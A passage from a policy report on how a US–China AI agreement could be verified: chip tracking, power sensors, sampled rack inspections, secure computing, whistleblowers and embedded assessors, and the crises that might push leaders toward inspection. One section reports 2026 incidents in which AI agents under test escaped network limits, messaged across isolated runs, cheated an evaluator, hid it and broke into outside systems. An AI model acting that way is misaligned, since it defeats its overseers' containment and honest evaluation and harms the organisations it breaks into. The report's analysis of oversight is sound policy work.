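| Does the declared work obey the rules? | It declares a model that should have failed a safety test | Tests on secure computers |
| Did the declared chips do any other work? | It leaves some of their working hours out of its records | Power sensors, taps on cables |
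| Are there any undeclared chips? | It builds a secret site | Chip registries, satellites, spies, whistleblowers |

Anyone trying to cheat will exploit the weakest part of the inspections, so an agency that had excellent sensors in declared data centres but could not find hidden ones would offer little protection. Declarations alone are not enough either. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China had rules or initiatives under which developers report on their own systems, but that these reports do not replace outside checks.

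Baker and colleagues group the tools into six layers: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors for power and similar signals, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. They think each layer alone could eventually be enough to answer all four questions. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and failed independently, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time. But failures may not be independent. For example, a secret site would escape both taps and sensors, because nobody would have installed any there.

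Shih and colleagues, the team of Chinese and Western researchers, divide the methods into three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Visits and interviews fit best under oversight, cryptographic records under proof, and sensors and secure chips under infrastructure. They also want both countries to be able to trust the research behind the tools. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for independent checks that do not expose a model's weights or trade secrets, which American companies would also want to protect.

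### Following the chips

A chip registry exposes few technical secrets because it doesn't show inspectors what the chips compute, but a rival could use it to choose targets.

Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips than search for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips, while a data centre can look like any other building. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared facility and install cameras to make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this immediately if they allowed access.

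Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret digital key. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem further away, but not closer. Someone could still cheat by extracting the key and having another machine answer in the chip's place, so the method depends on how well the chip protects its key.

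States could also smuggle chips, buy them through front companies or report working chips as scrapped. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe checks that could be in place within about a year, covering where chips are, who buys them and how they are used. They designed the checks for American export controls, though they think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. China would have to open its own factories before anyone could apply the checks to chips it makes for itself.

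### Satellites and power sensors

A government can study satellite images without its rival's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes methods like this from those that need access to a site or special rules for hardware. Coe and Vaynman found that most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

Satellites can detect construction sites, cooling equipment and waste heat, but they cannot show what the chips are computing. A government could also put a cluster underground, under water or inside an ordinary factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats a site of about 10,000 H100-equivalents as detectable, but acknowledges that this rests on a single analysis, which does not establish the smallest site analysts could find. It also says researchers have not studied deliberate concealment enough.

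Better satellites could even make agreement harder. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that technology which improves monitoring can also improve espionage.

Power sensors inside a data centre can help inspectors detect undeclared computing. Inspectors estimate how much electricity and time the declared work should take, then compare the estimate with the readings. If the work takes suspiciously long, or the chips draw more power than it needs, the chips may be doing other work as well. The readings do not reveal the code or the weights.

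The weakness is imprecision. If the estimate for a cluster of 100,000 chips could be off by 5%, a state could hide the work of 5,000 chips within the error. Reducing the error might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of sensors. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would struggle to tell training from other work by power use alone if a state were trying to deceive them. Brief access to the code would help inspectors learn what the work looks like when a host is being honest, but that is the access hosts are most reluctant to give.

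### Visits under managed access

Under managed access for AI, inspectors could enter the halls where the chips are but not the offices where engineers design models. They would leave their phones outside, and the host would turn off screens and cover any unusual cooling equipment. An escort would stay with them throughout, as was normal in nuclear arms control. But the inspectors would choose which racks to examine. At each rack, they would compare serial numbers with the registry, look for signs of tampering and check the cables.

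Inspectors would learn how many chips a site had and how they were connected, but not what the chips were computing. A host could hide chips by moving them before a visit or keeping them behind a false wall. Cameras with tamper-evident seals would make it harder to move chips secretly. To detect false walls, Baker and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's practice of checking a building's design, including during construction.

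Visits would reveal more if the treaty also limited how hosts could connect their chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything outside. The slow connection could carry a chatbot's answers to users, but not the constant exchange of data that a large training run needs. Inspectors could enforce this limit without seeing any code, and the limit would need only minor changes to existing technology. It suits a treaty that halts large training runs rather than one that permits some, because a company with permission to train could not do so efficiently on such a cluster. It would become less effective if developers found ways to train with less communication between chips.

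### What a random check can find

Inspectors cannot take every rack apart. Suppose a country declares 100,000 racks of 72 chips each and has secretly altered some of them so that sensors miss part of their work. If the altered share is *f* and inspectors check *n* racks at random, they will find at least one altered rack with a probability of about:

1 − (1−*f*)ⁿ

| Share of racks altered | Chips in those racks | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
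|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 7,200 | 26% | About 3,000 |

The second row is worrying because 7,200 chips running at H100 speeds could reach Scher and colleagues' proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days.

Repeated visits make detection more likely. If the country left the same 0.1% of racks altered for a year, and inspectors drew a new sample of 300 every quarter, their chance of finding an altered rack would rise to about 70%. If the tampering were skilled enough that inspectors recognised an altered rack only half the time, their chance of catching the larger fraud with 300 checks would fall from 95% to 78%.

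These figures apply only to declared sites, because inspectors cannot sample a building that is not on their list. A single altered rack can prove cheating, but an undeclared cluster could still exist even after thousands of racks pass inspection. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this uneven burden of proof among the main difficulties of checking an AI agreement.

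### Records that inspectors can check without reading

Power sensors and visits cannot show whether a model obeys a treaty's rules. For that, somebody or something has to examine the work itself. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes to keep collecting evidence separate from examining it. In outline, such a check could work like this:

1. Devices on a data centre's cables copy data that passes between the machines.
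2. The host keeps the copies and gives inspectors only a short digital fingerprint of each one. If the host later altered a record, its fingerprint would no longer match.
3. Inspectors choose some records at random.
4. A computer with no outside connection repeats the work in those records and compares the results.
5. Inspectors learn whether the records passed.

The host would have to commit to its records before knowing which ones inspectors would choose. The inspectors would never see the model, its training data or the code. The general principle, as Lawfare explains it, is that one party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other can confirm that the result is valid without seeing the data.

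Both sides still have to trust the computer that does the checking. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply the machines and guard them against tampering. The host controls the surrounding space, searches people as they leave and blocks radio signals, perhaps with a metal cage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes something similar, with simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way for the devices that collect the evidence to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides must trust. Inspectors would still need another way to judge the records.

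A state might forge records that give the expected answer when the computer repeats the work, even though its chips did something else. Researchers have proposed tests for such forgeries but have not solved the problem. Taps are also useless if the traffic is encrypted and the host will not share the key. Watching all the traffic between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around them.

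The same secure computer could test a finished model for dangerous abilities. The host would want to keep its weights secret, and the inspectors would want to keep their questions secret, since a developer who knew the questions could train the model to pass.

The technology is ready for less sensitive work. Some recent Nvidia chips offer confidential computing, which lets an approved program use data that neither the machine's owner nor the program's author can read. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of technology with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that a large-scale system for the most sensitive work may take a few years of intense effort.

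### Checks built into the chips

A chip could also produce evidence of its own use. A feature called secure boot allows it to start only with approved software, which could then issue signed certificates of what the chip had done, such as which code and data produced a model. These certificates would give inspectors the clearest evidence of any of these tools, while the code and data stayed encrypted. A stricter chip would block forbidden work, so it could constrain even a hidden cluster. But whoever controlled the permissions could also switch off a country's computers in a crisis.

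Relying on chips' secure computing features is currently the least secure of the technical approaches. Baker and colleagues mention that researchers, including a graduate student using a laptop, broke a certified Intel security component in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's secure computing features. A state would have far more resources, and would have its rival's chips in its own buildings. If a flaw could not be fixed, owners might have to replace the hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Beijing and Washington would also have to trust chips designed by companies in the other's country, such as Huawei.

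Separate devices attached to existing chips avoid some of these problems because designers can make them simple and let both sides inspect them. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. In June 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* still described tamper-proof enclosures as a proposed solution.

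### People who might talk

A large AI project involves many people, and any of them could reveal a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. The United States learned about much of Iraq's hidden weapons work only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

Inspectors could interview engineers about a few agreed matters, such as whether they had worked on a run missing from the declaration, and compare their answers. The questions would have to be narrow, because an engineer could give away a valuable method in one sentence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also suggests paying whistleblowers. An American programme pays people who report financial misconduct 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

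Governments could introduce these methods quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work. A state could choose loyal staff, watch them closely and threaten their relatives. An engineer in San Francisco who contacted an inspector would risk less than one in Beijing, so the method might favour China. Scher lists lie detectors as an option but notes that scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better ones because governments could abuse them.

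### Why counting chips may stop working

Most of these tools assume that dangerous AI needs many chips in one place. That assumption is weakening as more efficient methods reduce the number of chips needed and developers learn to spread a training run across distant sites. A project with 100,000 H100-equivalents could split them among 20 buildings of 5,000 each, half the size of the smallest site that *How to Catch a GPU* showed to be detectable.

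Research is even harder to detect than training. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But developers need larger experiments to learn whether an idea works at scale, so an agreement could still slow a secret programme by controlling the big clusters.

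AI that can carry out research also weakens the checks on people, because a secret project might need ten trusted employees instead of several hundred, leaving few potential defectors. The AI systems that do the work are easy to copy, and smaller ones can run on consumer hardware. Inspectors could monitor an automated researcher's every action with fewer legal and moral objections than if it were a person, but only where they knew it was running.

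Chip-based checks are therefore most useful for overseeing the largest projects over the next few years. They could give governments time to prepare for dangerous abilities before those abilities spread widely. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on computing or abilities could last indefinitely.

### Assessors inside American companies

Some AI companies already let outsiders examine their secrets. In 2025, METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk assessments using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section on the risks of automated research in another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence. Besides the published text, METR had seen five redacted passages,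 a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November, making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

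METR published a test of such access on 5 November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR also said that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated the acceleration.

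The redactions did not stop METR from publishing a conclusion the company might have preferred to avoid. But readers cannot check the most important evidence and have to trust METR. An American regulator may accept that, but Beijing would be relying on an American organisation's judgement of an American company when both had reasons to stay on good terms with Washington.

Redactions protect secrets from people who read the report, but not from the assessors who saw the evidence. Anthropic could use them because it was mainly worried about its competitors, who did not see the evidence. Under a treaty, China could ask for a Chinese assessor on the team, who might work for a competitor.

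An agency could recruit assessors from third countries, or isolate assessors on site while they worked. Baker and colleagues also suggest AI auditors, whose memory the host could wipe after each inspection. Both sides would first have to agree that the auditor was competent and that nobody had tampered with it.

Any organisation that holds such secrets becomes a target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key for using public models and another in which attackers probed its public systems. METR believes no sensitive information was obtained in either incident. An international agency with access to laboratories in both countries would attract far more capable attackers.

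### What a joint trial could settle

Much of this debate is about how well untested tools would work, and experiments could answer that. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes verification as a promising area for joint work and cites a Cold War precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of estimating their size. In 1990, the two governments agreed on new verification rules for a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests, and the US Senate approved the treaty.

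For AI, the two countries could hold a trial in a real data centre with a few thousand chips, perhaps in Singapore. One team would run declared work and sometimes hide a forbidden training run, while the other tried to find the hidden runs using sensors, taps and visits. The teams would then swap roles. If inspectors found all of 30 hidden runs, both governments could be fairly confident that the tools caught at least 90% of that kind of cheating. To show a catch rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, inspectors would have to find about 300 in a row. The trial should also include days with no cheating, to show how often inspectors raise false alarms.

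The same trial could measure what the inspections leak. Each side could give its best engineers everything its inspectors had recorded and ask them to reconstruct the host's methods. The host should use a realistic but harmless secret, such as an unpublished training technique of modest value. If the engineers worked out the secret, the tools would have failed, even if they had caught every hidden run.

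Before the trial, the two governments would have to choose which claims to check. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives two examples: that the model running on a cluster has passed certain tests, and that training uses agreed code and data. Amodo builds verification tools, so it benefits if governments want them, but it is right that a tool for checking one claim may be useless for checking another.

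IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the US–China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) goes further and proposes building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once leaders want to. Verification research has received little funding so far. In 2024, funders granted $4.1 million, less than the price of 150 Nvidia H100s, for work on secure devices attached to AI chips.

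A trial at a known data centre could not show whether inspectors would find a secret one. To test that, each government could hide a cluster of 1,000 chips on its territory and give the other side six months to find it using satellites, customs records and power data. Each would have to let its officials hide the site as well as they could. If the searchers failed, better sensors in declared data centres would not solve the problem. An agreement would then have to rely on whistleblowers and on tracking nearly every chip from the factory.

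## Whether fear of AI could outweigh fear of a rival

Better instruments would make inspection easier to accept, but leaders would still need a reason to want it. On 29 September 2026, four days after the White House announced a channel for AI incidents with China, President Trump said he had not wanted to do anything with Beijing "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he also described the race as having a winner, a loser and no second place. He would have to see AI as more dangerous, or the United States' lead as smaller, before inspection seemed worthwhile to him.

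### What two earlier crises produced

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters to Kennedy took about twelve hours to arrive and be decoded, while both countries' forces were on alert. American officials had proposed a direct link months before the crisis. The two governments signed an agreement to set one up in June 1963, and it opened that August. The link carried typed messages, which helped the leaders explain themselves quickly but gave them no new way to check each other's claims.

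During the crisis, Khrushchev agreed to let UN officials confirm that the missiles had left Cuba, but Fidel Castro refused to admit them, so American ships and aircraft photographed the missiles on the decks of departing Soviet ships. Although Khrushchev had agreed to inspections in Cuba, he refused them on Soviet territory the following July, when the two sides settled for a test ban that needed no inspectors.

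Chernobyl produced an agreement even faster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told the public two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. On 26 September, the IAEA's members adopted a convention requiring states to report any accident that might spread dangerous radiation across a border, and to say when and where it happened. It took effect a month later. Negotiators could work quickly because the IAEA had published guidelines on such reports in 1985. The convention gives nobody the right to visit the site of an accident, and governments may choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

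The Soviet Union also accepted military inspections on its territory in September 1986, but diplomats had been negotiating those since 1984. Chernobyl may have made Gorbachev more willing to agree. If so, it affected inspection by changing one leader's thinking, and the effect took more than a year, since the missile treaty that allowed resident inspectors was not signed until December 1987.

In both crises, governments quickly signed agreements that officials had already been working on, and those agreements let them warn each other. This reaches at most the second rung on the ladder of powers, where states file reports that nobody checks.

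### The break-ins of 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on hacking tasks got around the limits on their network access. They exchanged messages between test runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first brief from the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July and says OpenAI did not notice for days.

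More cases followed. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The Australian government says OpenAI took 84 days to report it, according to *OpenAI Defends Safety Record Amid Hack Fallout as Trump Touts AI Self-Regulation* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems in four incidents during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems.

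The UN panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives two readings of the Hugging Face breach. The immediate lesson is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The second reading, which the panel considers more serious, is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

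*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. It favors instead holding companies liable under laws that already work elsewhere.

The case for an inspection agency depends heavily on which side of this disagreement is right. If OpenAI was careless, American courts and regulators can deal with it, and Chinese officials have no need to inspect American laboratories. If the training methods are at fault, laboratories in Hangzhou that use similar methods have the same problem, and each government has reason to worry about what the other's companies are building.

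### How far an incident should move a leader

The panel and its critics can agree on every fact about the breach and still disagree about the danger. Suppose a president thinks advanced AI is either hard to control, in which case a race carries a 20% chance of disaster, or manageable, in which case the chance is 1%. At first he thinks there is a 10% chance that it is hard to control. He also thinks an escape like the one in July is three times as likely if AI is hard to control as if it is manageable. The numbers are invented, but they show how his estimate should change.

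| Independent escapes so far | Chance that AI is hard to control | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.9% |
| One | 25% | 5.8% |
| Two | 50% | 10.5% |

In the two-state model from the section on refusal, a state with a 70% chance of winning the race accepts an agreement only if its president thinks the chance of disaster is above 6%. After one AI escape, the president's estimate is still slightly below that threshold, and a second escape raises it above 6%.

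If he agrees with Tucker and colleagues, though, he may think that careless companies would have let agents escape whether or not AI was hard to control. He then learns nothing about the technology from the escapes, and his estimate stays at 2.9% after one incident or ten. Several escapes with a common cause, such as the same badly configured test network, should also count for less than several independent ones. And if he thinks the prize for winning is five times as large, he joins only if his estimate is above 22%. He would not join even if he were certain that AI is hard to control, because his estimate would then be 20%.

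### What changed in Washington and Beijing

The break-ins preceded a burst of diplomacy and company promises, but they did not cause all of it.

| Event in 2026 | Evidence that the break-ins caused it |
|---|---|
| UN panel's brief, 21 September | Strong, since the Hugging Face breach is its subject |
| Executives' call for a slowdown, 12 September | Moderate, because a researcher's resignation came only days before |
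| Xi's visit to Washington, late September | None, since Trump had invited him in May |
| US–China incident channel, 25 September | Moderate, because of its subject |
| American companies' voluntary accord, 29 September | Moderate, because it responded to public fear of AI |
| Tighter American chip controls, 16 November | None apparent |
| US–China statement on military AI, November | None apparent |

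When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Trump invited Xi to the White House for 24 September (Asia Times, 2026). The two leaders would therefore have met even if no agent had escaped. But the break-ins had just shown why one government might need to tell another that an intrusion was an accident, which may explain why the leaders agreed on an incident channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. A government can want a hotline for that reason without fearing AI very much.

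Four days after the channel, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with Trump. They promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check whether the controls worked, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. Some companies were already taking some of these measures. The text adds that it may eventually make sense to write these steps into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it.

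The accord is the clearest American response to public alarm, and it kept oversight in private hands. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the result as the United States sticking to self-regulation. On the day he signed it, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development and rejected calls for guardrails. Still, outside auditors could help an inspection agency later. They would give the companies practice in opening their records, and they would give American officials a domestic system that a treaty could build on. Belfield's plan for an agency also builds on domestic systems.

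Beijing's position changed less. China had called for risk testing and for sharing information about threats in July 2025, a year before the breach. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi said at the Washington summit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it might threaten humanity. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) described the UN panel's warning in some detail and identified both OpenAI and Hugging Face as American. A Chinese official could take the story as a warning about AI or about American companies.

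When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, rivalry was drawing their attention away from safety. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Allegations of Chinese spying connected with Nvidia were also in the news. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump also used the gathering to oppose global AI rules, while Xi urged the two countries to deal with the security risks together.

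Bessent explained the American view the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his argument that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this view, the AI to fear is the rival's, so more evidence that AI is dangerous would strengthen the case for staying ahead. People who hope that alarm will lead to inspection should find this more discouraging than Trump's indifference.

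### Pressure at home

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown, independent auditors and global cooperation on rules. He wrote that the previous few months had convinced him that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace. The endorsements took nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

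These are the people with the most to lose from a slowdown, so their warning deserves more weight than a campaigner's would. Within days, however, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split in the industry over the idea. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit and opposition from Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026. A company that wants to slow down without losing customers needs its competitors, including the Chinese ones, to slow down too, and only governments can arrange that.

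Amodei also warned that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). That would be March 2027. He gave the earliest date he considered possible, so he would not be proved wrong if it passed without a takeover. But politicians who remember only the date may take the next warning less seriously.

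Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale. The news site Transformer judged that AI decided few races, but groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's campaign groups did poorly. It considered strong AI legislation much more likely than before, though Trump could still veto it.

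None of those campaign issues requires a foreign inspector. A law on chatbots and children would not restrain a Chinese laboratory, and voters who oppose a data centre in their county are not asking for a treaty. The new Congress could hold hearings on the break-ins, require outside audits and fund research on verification. But it cannot make a president negotiate, and any treaty he signed would need Republican votes to reach two-thirds of the Senate.

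Polls suggest Americans like the general idea. In 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed a few thousand Americans and showed them arguments on both sides. About three-quarters then favoured a new international agency to regulate large AI projects. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever.

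Evidence from China is thinner. In 2023, a research centre in Beijing asked several hundred people about a proposal to pause the largest AI experiments. Only about a quarter supported a pause, but more than nine in ten wanted a framework for ethics and safety. The sample was small and the question was not about a treaty.

Support would probably fall if the poll question mentioned drawbacks. Americans who favour an international agency may not have pictured a Chinese engineer walking through a data centre in Virginia, and opponents of a treaty would make sure that voters did. Chinese leaders can also ignore opinion polls more easily than an American president facing an election. Public opinion is therefore more likely to help a willing American president accept inspections than to force an unwilling one to accept them.

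### A severe accident

Suppose that in 2027 AI agents being tested at a California company spread through payment systems and hospitals in both countries, and several hundred people die. The two governments could then reach an agreement on inspections in five steps. First, investigators would have to establish what happened. Second, they would have to conclude that similar systems elsewhere could do the same. Third, both leaders would have to accept that conclusion. Fourth, negotiators would have to finish a text while people were still afraid. Fifth, that text would have to provide for visits by inspectors as well as warnings. Even if each step had a 60% chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, the chance of completing all five would be only about 8%.

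The third step is the most likely to fail. Chinese officials would see an attack on Chinese hospitals coming from American servers, and would have only an American company's word that nobody had ordered it. The company's lawyers would advise it to say little. To check the company's claim, Chinese experts would need to read the agents' records, and would also learn from them how a leading American laboratory trains its models. The harm would also have to be similar in both countries, because a government whose country suffered most of the deaths would want compensation before it cooperated.

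The fifth step is nearly as weak. After Chernobyl, governments took five months to agree to warn each other of nuclear accidents, even though they were working from existing guidelines. Talks on the missile treaty that brought inspectors to Votkinsk took six years. If an AI accident happened before officials had drafted and tested an inspection scheme, leaders would probably sign what was ready, such as a duty to report through the existing channel.

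### A slow build-up of evidence

In this scenario, mounting evidence leads the two governments to negotiate without a deadly disaster first. Incidents accumulate, the UN panel publishes a report each year, and outside assessors find the same faults in model after model. Scientists from both countries agree on what the evidence means, officials gradually revise their estimates of the risk, and advisers persuade their leaders to negotiate.

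The panel points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, which is a good argument for pooling reports. But the panel covers only civilian AI, makes no recommendations, and depends on what companies disclose. If a company waits 84 days to report a break-in, the panel's evidence can be badly out of date.

Failure is most likely at the last step, when leaders have to act without a deadline. Each incident is only a little worse than the last, so people get used to them, and leaders can always wait for next year's report. Governments sometimes act on scientific evidence before the worst happens. In 1987, two years after British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer, governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. But chemical companies were already developing substitutes, and no country expected refrigerants to make it the dominant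 world power.

Evidence that AI is dangerous can also make winning look more valuable. A system that can break into a well-defended company is both frightening and useful as a weapon. In the two-state model, suppose the evidence doubles a leading state's estimates of both the chance of disaster and the value of winning. Its estimated chance of disaster rises from 2.9% to 5.8%, but the chance at which it would join an agreement rises from 6% to 10%, so it ends up further from joining than before.

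### A race neither side can win

Trump said he was doing little with China because America was ahead, so losing the lead would remove that reason. In the model, a state with a 70% chance of winning will join when it puts the chance of disaster above 6%. If its chance of winning falls to 50%, that threshold falls to 2%. A president who put the chance of disaster at 2.9% would then change his decision without learning anything new about AI. Losing the lead could persuade leaders who never come to fear AI very much.

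Chinese companies would first have to match American ones in AI, and Washington would have to believe that they had. Both governments would then have to conclude that neither could pull ahead again, and prefer a verified limit on AI to continuing an expensive race.

Washington is most likely to reject the idea that parity would last. Trump said in September that the United States was "leading by a lot", and Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in chips. If a Chinese model overtook the best American ones, officials who believed this would blame smuggled chips or copied answers and tighten controls, expecting to be ahead again within a year. The period just before parity might be the most dangerous, since a leader who sees an advantage shrinking has a reason to use it.

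Each government would also have to be able to see that it was level with its rival. By the 1970s, the superpowers could count each other's missiles from space. A government that cannot see its rival's unreleased AI models may think it is ahead when the two are level, or fear that it is behind and race harder. Governments would therefore have to exchange some information before they could reach an agreement.

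### New leaders

The Constitution bars Trump from a third elected term, so the United States will have a new president in January 2029. China's Communist Party is due to hold a congress in 2027, at which Xi could keep his position or begin to hand it over. A new leader of either country might fear AI more, or want a historic agreement. That leader would have to put like-minded officials in charge, make an offer the other country could trust, and keep enough support at home to carry it out.

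In Washington, an inspection agreement would be most likely to fail in the Senate. A Democratic president who feared AI would need many Republican senators to approve inspections by China, and they might well refuse. Trump would have a better chance of winning those votes if he changed his mind, because few Republicans could accuse him of weakness. He objects to global schemes, but he has said he wants a nuclear treaty that includes China. A two-country deal on AI that he could take credit for is possible.

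Leaders can change their minds in office. Ronald Reagan began his presidency with a large military build-up but later signed a missile treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. He had come to fear that a nuclear war could start by accident, and he had a Soviet partner who wanted a deal. Finding a willing partner is harder than coming to fear the technology. If an American president became willing to accept inspections in 2029 and China's leader did not, the United States would again have to choose between racing and slowing down alone.

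Waiting until 2029 also has a cost, because the chips needed to build dangerous systems may be much harder to track by then.

### When a crisis makes agreement harder

COVID-19 is a recent case in which the United States and China faced the same danger. Local officials in Wuhan silenced doctors who raised the alarm. Trump blamed China for the virus, and some Chinese officials suggested that the American army had brought it. Investigators sent by the World Health Organization (WHO) reached Wuhan in January 2021, a year into the pandemic, and complained that they could not get raw data on early cases. WHO members adopted a pandemic treaty in 2025, but it gives the organisation no power to inspect laboratories or order governments to act. The United States had left the negotiations by then.

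Millions of people died in that pandemic, so even a large shared disaster does not guarantee cooperation. The dispute also shows that secrecy tends to increase after an accident, because the country where it started has the best evidence and the most to lose by sharing it. An AI company would have the same incentive to withhold evidence, and its government might support it, particularly if the records also revealed a hacking tool that an intelligence agency wanted to keep.

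Fear can also lead states to arm. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union built up its long-range missiles through the 1960s. Some of this buildup was already planned, but Soviet leaders had also learned what it was like to back down from a weaker position. A Chinese government that fared badly in an AI crisis might decide it needed better AI of its own, in places nobody could inspect.

The United States and China could reduce these dangers by agreeing, while relations are calm, on what happens after a serious incident. The company responsible would have to preserve its agents' records, and a small group of experts from both countries and a third could examine the part that shows what the agents were told to do. A company could prepare such records without revealing how it trained the model. The experts would be much less intrusive than inspectors because they would see only one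 set of files, and only after an incident. They could still tell both leaders whether anyone had ordered the attack, which is what the leaders would most need to know before deciding whether to fear the technology or each other.

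## What an agency could do if a great power cheats or leaves

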